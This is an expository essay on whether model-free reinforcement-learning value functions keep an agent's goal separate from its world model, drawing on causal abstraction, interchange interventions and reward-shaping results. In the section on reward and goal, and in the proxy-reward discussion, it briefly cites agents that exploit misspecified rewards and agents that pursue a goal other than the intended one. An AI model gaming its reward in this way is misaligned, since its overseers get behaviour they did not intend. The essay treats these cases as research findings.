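# How model-free value functions combine goals and knowledge of the world

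## Value functions, world models and the requirement of separate parts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many of the best-known methods are model-free, meaning that the agent learns how good each action is in each situation, but its designers train no part of it to predict the action's effects. Such an agent can do very well while storing what looks like only one kind of number. This makes it a difficult case for anyone trying to tell whether a neural network is an agent by looking inside it, because an agent is usually thought to have a goal, a model of the world, and a planner that uses the model to serve the goal. It is not obvious that a model-free agent has or needs these parts.

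### States, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each new state, which depends only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s′) gives the number the agent receives from the training environment for arriving in s′. (Some textbooks make the reward depend on the state and action instead, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.) A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

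The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ], starting at s₀ = s, with π choosing every action.

The action value Qπ(s, a) is the same expectation with one change: the first action is a, whatever π would have done, and π takes over afterwards. For the best possible policy, researchers write V⋆ and Q⋆, and V⋆(s) is simply the largest of the Q⋆(s, a). These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

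Q⋆(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′) + γ · max Q⋆(s′, a′) ], where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′.

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, notes that the optimal values are the only solution of this equation. So a condition that links each state only to its immediate successors is enough to determine a sum of rewards over the whole future. Once an agent has Q⋆, it can choose well without looking ahead, by picking the action with the largest value.

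A small example from the same survey makes this concrete. A corridor has five cells in a column. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or the bottom cell, and only the bottom cell pays a reward, of 1. In each of the three cells between, the agent can move up or down. If γ is 0, only one action has any value, the last step down. If γ is 1, moving up from the middle cell is worth as much as moving down, since the agent can still turn round and collect the reward later, so the values give it no guidance there. With γ = 0.9 the optimal action values are these:

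| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next to the top) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 (next to the bottom) | 0.81 | 1 |

The entry 0.729 is the value of stepping up from cell 2 and then taking the three steps down to the reward. The reward arrives on the fourth move, so it is multiplied by 0.9 three times.

Q-learning is the classic way to find such a table without knowing P. The agent starts with arbitrary entries, acts, sees where it lands and what it gets, and adjusts one entry:

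Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Suppose α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the agent walks straight down the corridor three times. The first walk changes only the entry for the last step, "down from cell 3", which rises to 0.5. On the second walk, "down from cell 2" rises to 0.225, because its update now uses the value stored for cell 3. On the third, "down from cell 1" reaches about 0.10. With enough visits to every state and action, and a learning rate that shrinks suitably, the table converges to Q⋆. This requires the agent to try actions that look inferior, which it usually does by acting at random a small fraction of the time.

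P does not appear in that update. The environment supplies s′ and the reward, the agent uses each once, and the table keeps only their effect on a stored value. Deleting the reward function after training would therefore not change how the agent acts.

For problems too large for a table, a neural network takes the state as input and computes the action values. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) notes that the target depends on the network's own current estimates, so it moves as the network learns.

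### With and without a model

A model-based agent in the corridor first learns the transition and reward functions, for instance that "down" from cell 2 leads to cell 3 and that the bottom cell gives a reward of 1. It then chooses actions by search or by solving the Bellman equation with the learned functions. A model-free agent uses sampled experience directly, without knowing or estimating a model (*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Some methods fall in between, such as the successor representation, which stores how much the agent can expect to visit each state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates two roles in a model-based system. The world model is descriptive, since it approximates how states evolve under actions, and the planner is normative, since it picks actions to meet an objective. The paper treats these roles as distinct even when engineers train both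 parts together.

"Model-free" describes how people trained an agent and leaves open what the training produced. A world model here means information inside the agent, or recoverable from it, that predicts what follows from each action. Nothing in the definition of Q-learning rules out a network that learns some of this information. The term "world model" is also used more loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give criteria for a network that represents the state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, can keep track of where everything is now and still hold no prediction of what would happen if the agent pushed a door.

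Model-free agents come in two designs. *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) separates value-based methods, which estimate Q⋆, from policy-based methods, which search for a good policy directly. At every decision, a value-based network computes a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic system has two networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates value during training. The learning rule uses the critic's estimates to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the actor more likely to repeat those that turned out better. Engineers can discard the critic after training, since the actor chooses the actions.

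This matters when looking for a value function inside a trained network. A value-based network outputs action values directly, in units of reward. An actor typically outputs preferences, which it turns into probabilities. Adding 1,000 to every preference leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the preferences need not equal action values. An actor may well have learned something about value in order to compute its preferences, but its design does not guarantee this, so an argument about what action values contain does not automatically apply to actors.

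The corridor agent above has one goal, fixed by its training. A goal-conditioned agent takes a description of the goal, g, as a further input and learns Q(s, a, g), with a reward r(s, g) that depends on the goal. The goal can be a particular state to reach, but Letcher and colleagues allow any function of the state. With "top" and "bottom" as its goals, a goal-conditioned agent in the corridor would need twelve numbers instead of six, and P would be the same for both goals. *EVOKE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, builds on the fact that an action's effects are the same under every goal, while its value depends on the goal. In its example, an agent is on a checkout page. It should place the order if the goal is to buy now, and go back to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. An agent that has only met each page under one goal can manage by learning which click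 goes with which page. Varying the goal on the same page pushes the agent to use what it knows about the consequences of its actions.

### Reward and goal

A trained agent may not end up with the goal that its reward function expresses, so the two should not be equated. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports a well-known thesis, the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Even if it is true, this thesis is about which goals a reward can express and doesn't settle which goal an agent acquires through training.

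A reward can differ from what the designer wanted and from what the trained agent pursues. In the survey's example of the first problem, a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Even when the reward is well chosen, the agent may learn to pursue something else. The corridor agent always found its reward at the bottom during training, and if someone now moves the reward to the top, the table still sends the agent down. Its goal could be described as the reward, which it now looks for in the wrong place, or as the bottom cell, which it still reaches every time. Its training experience fits both descriptions. Below, "reward" therefore always means the number that the training environment gave the agent, and "goal" means whatever the trained agent pursues, if it pursues anything.

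### Checking a network against an algorithm

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent keeps its goal separate from its knowledge, because a lookup table and a planner can choose the same actions in every state. The usual tool for examining an agent's internals is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. To describe a network faithfully, an algorithm should match more than its outputs: changing one of the algorithm's variables and making the corresponding change in the network should have corresponding effects.

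The corridor from the earlier example now has two signs at its entrance. One shows whether the reward is at the top or the bottom. The other shows whether the controls are wired normally or crossed, so that pressing "down" moves the agent up. A natural algorithm for this task has three variables. G is the goal, top or bottom. W is the world model, here a single bit, normal or crossed, which determines where each action leads. A is the action, which the planner computes by choosing the button that, under W, moves the agent towards G.

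In a base input, the reward is at the bottom and the wiring is normal, so the algorithm presses "down". In a source input, the reward is at the top and the wiring is crossed, so it again presses "down". An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives G the value it has under the source input. The algorithm then has a goal at the top and normal wiring, so it presses "up". Neither input produces "up" by itself, which makes the prediction sharp.

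The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network. They run it on the source input and record the activity of the part thought to carry the goal. Then they run it on the base input, overwrite that part's activity with the recording, and let the computation continue. If the network presses "up", the swap counts as a match. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if every permitted swap matches. This is rare in real networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that match. This accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if both signs vary at random in the corridor, half of all goal swaps replace a goal with the same goal, and overwriting a part that has no effect would still score 50%.

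The swap depends on knowing which part of the network stands for which variable, and the alignment map specifies this. In the simplest case, it assigns particular neurons to each variable. Networks often spread information across neurons, though, so Geiger and colleagues allow a change of coordinates first. They illustrate it with two variables that are encoded in a pair of neurons through a 20-degree rotation. If G and W in the corridor example were coded as numbers and rotated the same way, one neuron would hold roughly 0.94 G + 0.34 W and the other 0.94 W − 0.34 G. Neither neuron would carry the goal alone, so overwriting either one would disturb both variables. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees puts G on one axis and W on the other. The experimenter makes the swap in these new coordinates, then converts the result back into neural activity.

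Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers learn it. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, training finds a small subspace of the network's activity in which swaps produce the algorithm's outputs. The search has to be limited in which maps it may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if the maps are unrestricted.

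A swap needs a source input under which the variable takes a different value. The goal-conditioned agent at the two signs provides one, but the original corridor agent does not, because its goal and its wiring never varied. Any goal it has is in its weights and is the same on every input. For such an agent, the experimenter must compare networks trained on different rewards or in different corridors, which isn't the experiment the method's users normally run.

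### Disjointness and locality

The demand for separate parts can now take an exact form. Let φ be an invertible change of coordinates on the network's activity, applied layer by layer. The disjointness requirement is that there exist sets of the new coordinates Z_G, Z_W and Z_A, none of them empty and no two sharing a member, such that for every base input x and all source inputs x′ and x″,

N(x; Z_G from x′, Z_W from x″) = plan( G(x′), W(x″) ).

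The left side is the action the network takes on x after both swaps, and the right side is the action the algorithm computes from the goal of one source and the world model of the other. Setting x′ or x″ equal to x gives the single swaps. Z_A carries the planner's result, and the planner is whatever computation leads from Z_G and Z_W to Z_A. In practice the action is usually the network's output, so Z_A is fixed beforehand and the main task is to identify Z_G and Z_W.

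The locality requirement also limits each of the three sets to at most k coordinates, where k is much smaller than the width of the network, and requires them to lie in an identifiable place, such as a given layer. Locality and disjointness are independent requirements. If the goal fills one half of the coordinates and the world model fills the other, the network satisfies disjointness but not locality. A network that represents both in the same ten neurons satisfies locality, but it fails disjointness if no permitted change of coordinates separates them.

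The formal definitions require disjointness but not locality. Beckers and Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* restates as a map that computes each variable of the algorithm from "non-overlapping sets of neurons". Geiger and colleagues likewise define an alignment by "non-overlapping, non-empty cells", with one further cell for everything the algorithm ignores. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains the underlying idea that one high-level variable captures the effect of a whole cluster of low-level ones. These definitions don't limit the size of a cell. Researchers introduce locality in practice, when they fix the size of the intervention before they search or look for a low-rank subspace.

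Experiments with language models suggest that this choice matters a lot. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for the next sub-goal of a model writing code, and found it in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. When they transplanted those outputs into the model as it wrote a program in another language, it usually wrote the same operation in the new syntax. The 122 heads are spread across layers 28 to 55 of a 64-layer model, and the model kept most of its performance when the researchers cut those heads off from the task description. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250 heads. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that overwriting the agent's position or the goal's position in a single layer changed the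 model's action in none of 456 runs, while overwriting all layers always did. Overwriting every layer is close to running the model on the other input, so the all-layer result is weak evidence for a goal variable. The single-layer result is evidence against a goal that sits in any one layer.

Applying causal abstraction to agency extends the theory. Its definitions concern algorithms in general, and the main worked example in Geiger and colleagues is the task of deciding whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation. The three parts come from a different literature, on what makes a system an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that agent-like structure consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes an internal world model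 and a search process, and calls this a structural property, not a behavioural one. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* also lists such parts, but allows that in a single agent they may form an "intertwined mess", so long as they are present in some form. A test for agency would have to use goal, world model and action as the algorithm's variables, and then treat a failed match as evidence that the network is not an agent. Causal abstraction does not justify that last step, because a failed match shows only that this algorithm, under these maps, does not describe the network.

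### The question

Suppose a network acts well by using learned action values, but no permitted alignment separates its goal from its knowledge of the world. Is the network still an agent? If so, what is wrong with requiring separate parts? There are four main answers.

- The network has a goal and knowledge of the world, merged in the same numbers, and a test that insists on separate parts wrongly rejects it.
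- An agent must be able to combine its goal and its knowledge afresh, which takes separate parts, so the test is right to reject a network that has only a value function.
- Agency is a matter of what a system does across a range of circumstances, so the layout of its insides does not settle the question either way.
- A sufficiently competent agent contains a world model after all, because one can recover it from the agent's policy, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue, or from its action values for enough goals, as Letcher and colleagues do.

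## The argument that a value function merges goal and world

The case against requiring separate parts starts from the Bellman equation, where the reward function and the transition function sit inside the same sum. Step by step, it runs:

1. The action value Q depends jointly on the reward function r and the transition function P.
2. Different combinations of r and P can produce the same action values, so a change in what is worth getting and a change in how the world works can call for the same change in the stored numbers.
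3. A network that has learned only action values therefore need not have one part that carries its goal and another that carries its knowledge of the world.
4. Such a network can still be an agent, because it picks actions according to what they lead to and how good that is.
5. The disjointness requirement accepts a network as an agent only if non-overlapping parts carry its goal and its world model.
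6. So a disjointness requirement gives a false negative: it rejects some networks that are agents.

The steps in this argument come from different writers, and Beren Millidge comes closest to combining them in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). Millidge argues that model-free agents aren't divided into a world model, a planner and a reward function, and that building them without these divisions is usually sensible. The post does not discuss tests for agency, so the last two steps go beyond it.

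Premise 1 is close to a matter of definition. For a fixed policy π, the action value is

Qπ(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′), where the sum is over all states s′,

and M(s, a, s′) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to arrive in s′ after taking a in s and following π from then on. M depends on how the world works and r on what the environment rewards. Q keeps only the sum of their products. Someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. The policy ties the two together further, because the best policy depends on the reward, so a new reward usually changes M as well.

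Q⋆ contains some information about what actions do, as well as about the goal. One might object that values contain only the goal, and *Agentic World Modeling* does list a value function on the normative side of its division, as one form a planner can take. But *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that an agent with only V⋆, the value of states alone, also needs P to work out which action leads to the better state. An agent can act on Q⋆ without P because, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, Q⋆ already accounts for an action's long-term effects. If an engineer swaps what two buttons do in a corridor where one moves the agent left and the other moves it right, V⋆ stays the same in every cell, but the two entries of Q⋆ in each cell change places, so Q⋆ depends on what the buttons do.

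Premise 4 rests more on intuition. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post, asks whether goal-directed behaviour is simply what model-based agents do. One reply gives three counterexamples: AlphaZero without its search (board games), OpenAI Five (Dota 2) and AlphaStar (StarCraft II). All three are model-free and still seem fairly goal-directed. They are imperfect examples because they choose moves with a policy network, which need not contain action values. The deep Q-networks that learned to play Atari games fit the premise better.

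### Two buttons, four agents, two tables

An agent has two buttons, a and b, and there are two possible outcomes, X and Y. Either a leads to X and b to Y, or the reverse. One outcome pays a reward of 1, the other pays nothing, and the episode ends after a single press. An engineer trains four agents, one under each combination of wiring and reward. Their action values, with a first and b second, come out like this:

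| | a leads to X, b to Y | a leads to Y, b to X |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants X | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Agent wants Y | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The four combinations of belief and goal produce only two different tables of values. Suppose the engineer wants to change the goal of the agent in the top left from X to Y without changing its knowledge of the buttons. The engineer would swap the two values, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1). A colleague who wants to keep the old goal but has just rewired the buttons would make the same swap to update the agent's knowledge. If both make their edits, the table returns to (1, 0), which is correct because an agent with goal Y and crossed buttons should press a. Let g be +1 if the goal is X and −1 if it is Y, and let w be +1 for the original wiring and −1 for the crossed wiring. Then Q(a) − Q(b) = g · w, so the table stores only the product of g and w.

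No choice of coordinates on such a table can meet the disjointness requirement. The agents in the top left and the bottom right have identical tables, so they have the same numbers in whichever coordinates an experimenter picks as the goal. To meet the requirement, transplanting those numbers into a third agent would have to make X its goal if they came from the top left and Y if they came from the bottom right, which is impossible because the numbers are the same.

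This proof covers agents whose goal and wiring were fixed during training. The agent in the earlier example reads its goal and wiring from two separate signs, so its first layers can represent them separately even if its final action values combine them. If they do, the agent may pass.

The example also poses a problem for those who use it, because if the top-left and bottom-right agents are identical inside, it is hard to see what makes it true that one wants X and the other wants Y. They differ only in their histories and surroundings. A critic can fairly say that a number does not contain both factors if neither can be recovered from it, and that these agents want neither X nor Y and merely have a habit of pressing a.

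Human choices raise the same ambiguity, but further tests can help resolve it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but believe they are better for her health. An assistant that wants to help needs to know which, because it should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Her choice alone fits both explanations, but someone could offer her healthy ice cream and see what she does, because she has beliefs and preferences beyond a ranking of two dishes. Further tests would reveal nothing more about the two-button agents, so the argument needs an agent with a larger table to make premise 4 plausible.

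### A worthless prize and a locked door

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells numbered from left to right. It can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, moving right has a value of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1.

Now one of two things happens, and the agent relearns until its values are accurate again. Either the prize in cell 5 becomes worthless, or someone locks a door between cells 3 and 4. The values of moving right become:

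| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first learned | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Worthless prize | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In cells 1 to 3, moving left is also worth 0 in both cases, so an agent there has no reason to prefer either direction. Those six entries are the same whether the prize has lost its worth or the door is locked, and only cell 4 differs. If the experimenter lifts the agent over the locked door into cell 4, it steps right and collects its reward, whereas after the prize has lost its worth, it has no preference there either.

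So in the corridor, changing the goal and changing the belief require different edits, but those edits overlap heavily. This supports the argument better than the two buttons did. The agent behind the door still has something that looks like a goal, which a single well-chosen test reveals, but most of the numbers that encode this goal also encode the layout of the corridor.

This agent is a less clear case against the disjointness requirement, though, because a change of coordinates can separate its goal from its world model. The entry for cell 4 equals the worth of the prize. The entry for cell 3 divided by the entry for cell 4 is 0.9 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked, whatever the prize is worth. An experimenter who may use division can therefore treat the entry for cell 4 as the goal and the ratio as the world model. Rotating the coordinates is not enough, because the door makes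 no fixed contribution to the values that the experimenter could swap in or out. Locking it lowers the entry for cell 3 by 0.9 when the prize is worth 1 and by 1.8 when it is worth 2. If the prize is worth nothing, even division fails, because every entry is 0 whether or not the door is open. Whether this agent passes therefore depends on which maps the test permits and which situations it includes.

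Larger environments usually leave more ambiguity about the transition function, because many of their states have the same value under a single goal. Letcher and colleagues point out that in a deterministic maze with one prize, the optimal value of a position depends only on its distance from the prize. If two side passages are equally far from the prize, they have the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which passage a given action leads to. This is an instance of value equivalence, in which different transition functions produce exactly the same values. More goals reduce the ambiguity, which is why Letcher and colleagues need enough of them to recover the transition function.

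### Bonuses and starting values

Results on reward shaping give premise 2 a more general basis. Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to stumble on the real one. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extras. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the bonus

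F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The γΦ(s′) in the bonus for one move cancels the −γΦ(s′) in the discounted bonus for the next, so in the long run the bonuses along any path add up to −Φ of the starting state. The shaped action value is therefore Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets Φ equal to the optimal values, with 0 for the final cell. In cell 2, the value of moving right drops from 0.81 to 0 and the value of moving left drops from about 0.656 to about −0.154, so moving right is still better by the same margin.

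Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the same effect without bonuses. One learner starts from a table Q₀ and receives the bonuses on top of the ordinary reward, while a second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward. When both go through the same experience, the second learner's temporal-difference error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because its table started with Φ added, and this term equals the bonus that the first learner receives. The two errors are therefore equal, so by induction both tables change by the same amount at every step. The tables always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on the gaps between action values, including the usual ways of mixing in random exploration, then gives both learners the same probabilities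 for their next action.

The two learners behave identically at every stage of learning, but we would ordinarily describe them differently. One gets an extra reward for moving closer to the prize, which sounds like an additional desire. The other starts with higher values for the cells nearer the prize, which sounds like a belief.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's result unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This seems too harsh for tables, because two learners with the same action probabilities will on average gather the same experience and so largely meet the condition anyway. The worry is more serious for a neural network, because each update changes the values of many states at once and Wiewiora's proof concerns tables. Starting values also matter. *Improving the Effectiveness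 of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case where Φ equals the optimal values. Every optimal action then has a shaped value of 0, so if the table starts at 0, trying an optimal action leaves its entry equal to those of untried actions. If the table starts slightly below 0, the optimal action's entry rises above those of untried actions as soon as the agent tries it.

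The equivalence is also limited in what it can prove about goals. Shaping by a potential never changes which policies are best, so it can't turn an agent that wants X into one that wants Y. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other transformation guaranteed to preserve the best policies is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Wiewiora's result therefore supports premise 2 only for bonuses that look like new goals but aren't. For other changes in reward, the support has to come from the two-button example.

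### Why merging pays

Millidge argues that engineers build agents that merge goals and knowledge because keeping them separate takes a lot of computation. In a fully factored agent, engineers can replace the world model, the reward function or the planner without changing the other two. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly notes that one can at least identify a model-based agent's world model and value function as separate data structures in memory, even if nobody can interpret either. But a factored agent has to plan again at every decision. With two actions per step, an exhaustive search twenty steps ahead compares about a million sequences, while an agent with learned action values compares two numbers. The second agent did the work of looking ahead during training, so each later decision takes very little computation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*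 calls this amortised, as opposed to direct, optimisation.

Merging can also save storage. An environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4 million transition probabilities but only 4,000 action values. A factored agent must also learn things that don't matter for its present goal, in case they matter for another. In Millidge's account, a network trained only on reward learns what is relevant to that reward and permanently loses the rest. Permanent loss is too strong as a general claim, given what Letcher and colleagues recovered from agents with only a few goals, but training only on reward does put pressure on a network to discard what is irrelevant to that reward.

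Merging goal and world makes an agent less flexible, because what it learned for one reward may serve it badly under another. *Agentic World Modeling* adds that merging makes it harder for the people in charge to find out whether a failure came from wrong predictions or wrong aims. Millidge describes a trade-off curve with designs for a single task near the merged end, designs for many tasks nearer the factored end, and humans and large networks at various points between. If that is right, separation comes in degrees, and a test that requires complete separation will reject systems that merge the two for efficiency.

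Even in training, merging is not always more efficient. In *Foresee then Evaluate*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2021) attribute some of the difficulty of learning values to the "entanglement of reward signals and environmental dynamics". They split the calculation between a predictor, which produces a compact summary of the expected future, and an evaluator, which assigns a return to that summary. This can give the exact action value if the evaluator is linear, and gives a lower bound if it is only convex. On simulated control tasks, their agents outperformed counterparts that used ordinary value estimation, and also performed well when rewards were delayed.

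A network with two distinct parts and a network with none can compute the same function Q, so the mathematics of Q does not determine how a network computes it. Premise 3 is therefore justified only as the claim that a value-based network need not have separate parts. How often trained networks lack them is an empirical question. The separation is incomplete even in Tang and colleagues' design. The predictor forecasts what happens under the agent's current policy, which the agent learned in pursuit of reward, so the agent's goal still influences what the predictor learns.

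### Goals that shape how the world is described

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that an agent's picture of the world and its sense of what is desirable arise together from its goal. Standard reinforcement learning defines the states first and then attaches rewards to them. The paper instead starts with a goal and derives the states from it. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a single class, called a telic state, from the Greek for purpose.

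Amir and colleagues give the example of walking to a park by one of six routes. If the only goal is to arrive, all six routes belong to one telic state. If the goal also includes getting coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and the others form another. The added goal changes how the agent groups the routes, even though the streets are the same. The idea goes back to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects under a concept such as "cup" because they serve the same purpose. Amir and colleagues predict that brain regions usually thought to represent either states or values encode both jointly, and they cite findings that prefrontal areas mix value information with map-like information.

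If agents represent things this way, then requiring a goal-free description of the world, separate from the goal, means requiring something agents don't have. But the framework only partly supports this argument, because it assumes that the agent keeps a fixed model of its environment, which it needs to estimate which experiences a policy will produce. The agent's categories depend on its goal, but some of its knowledge of what leads to what stays the same when the goal changes. For example, knowing which streets lead past the café is useful only to someone who wants coffee, but it is still knowledge about streets. The framework also barely addresses action values. It is meant to complement reward-based learning, and most of its predictions about the brain are still speculative.

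### Whether a forecast can contain a goal

One objection would stop the argument at premise 4. An action value is a forecast of future reward, and forecasting something, such as rain, doesn't amount to wanting it. On this view, the table contains beliefs about a signal that somebody else controls, so looking for a goal in it is a mistake.

The objection draws on a sound distinction between value and utility. A utility is a number assigned to an outcome according to how much the agent wants it, regardless of how likely or distant it is. In the corridor, the natural utilities are 1 for reaching cell 5 and 0 for everything else. The value of a state also depends on the dynamics, the discount and the policy. Cell 4 has the highest value, while cell 5 has a value of 0 because the episode ends there. Someone who read these values as utilities would wrongly conclude that the agent most wants to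 be in cell 4 and doesn't care about reaching cell 5.

People do conflate reward with value when they build reward functions. By Marklund and colleagues' definition, a proxy reward does this if, up to scaling and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV⋆ for some β above 0, where r is the true reward and V⋆ is the optimal value function. In their smallest example, an agent can reach a large reward M only through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and afterwards must spend a long time in a state with zero reward. If the proxy assigns even M/20 to the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy can be to stay there forever, which gives a true average reward of −1, the worst possible. They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed the ladder towards a key and stayed on the top rung.

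So the value function is not a utility function, and its highest values don't directly show what the agent's ends are. But the argument requires only that the goal shaped the values and that the values guide what the agent does. A weather forecaster can predict rain without caring whether it rains, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted value is not indifferent to what it predicts. If it always took the action with the lowest value instead, the same table would make it avoid the prize. Strictly, then, the goal belongs to the table together with the rule for using it. Having a separate rule doesn't satisfy the disjointness requirement, because the rule is the same for every goal and only the table varies.

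A subtler version of the worry concerns what could make the action values wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that beliefs are judged by what is true and goals by what is good, and suggests that they may therefore require different mathematics. By that standard, a table of action values looks like belief while the agent is learning, since every update moves an entry towards the reward the agent actually receives. If someone empties cell 5 during training, the values fall to zero and the agent stops heading there. If someone empties it after training, the agent keeps heading there because the table is no longer updated.

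## The argument that an agent must have separate parts

A defender of the disjointness requirement can accept that action values mix the reward with the dynamics, and that a network trained on them need not represent the two separately. But they reject the premise that such a network is an agent. They can add that almost anything would count as an agent under a looser test, that separate parts let us predict how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried, and that people can inspect or change such a system one part at a time.

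### Alignment maps that do the network's work

A test based on causal abstraction is empty unless it restricts the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activity, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information.
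- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the algorithm into the map. Suppose the network reads the two signs at the corridor's entrance, so that both its goal G and its wiring W vary. There are only countably many inputs, so only countably many patterns of activity can arise in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give G's coordinate a different value for every input, and do the same for W's. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, and therefore determines both the goal and the wiring.

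An experimenter now takes G's coordinate from one input and W's from another. No single input produces that combination, so the builder of the map can choose which pattern of activity it translates back into. The builder works out what the algorithm would do, say press "up", and picks a pattern from which the network also presses "up". There are uncountably many such patterns, so the builder can use a different one each time, which keeps the map invertible. The spare coordinates carry earlier variables forward, and the same construction works in the next layer. With the finished map, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every possible swap, even if the network never combines a goal with a wiring in the way the algorithm does.

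This proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They first used a network 16 neurons wide, whose task was to decide whether two pairs of items stand in the same relation. Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, the most flexible maps matched the algorithm on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing. They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although the two smallest models never learned the task even with full training.

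The trained maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model itself learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This is some reason to allow only linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

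The theorem does not apply to the two-button agents, which have identical tables, because they break its second condition. A network that reads its goal and wiring from signs usually keeps that information in its hidden layers, so it would pass with unrestricted maps even if it did no planning.

### Features that only look causal

Linear maps may also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no competent language model follows: write a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". They imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English model. The neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before, yet a linear map can still make it look as if gender controls the verb.

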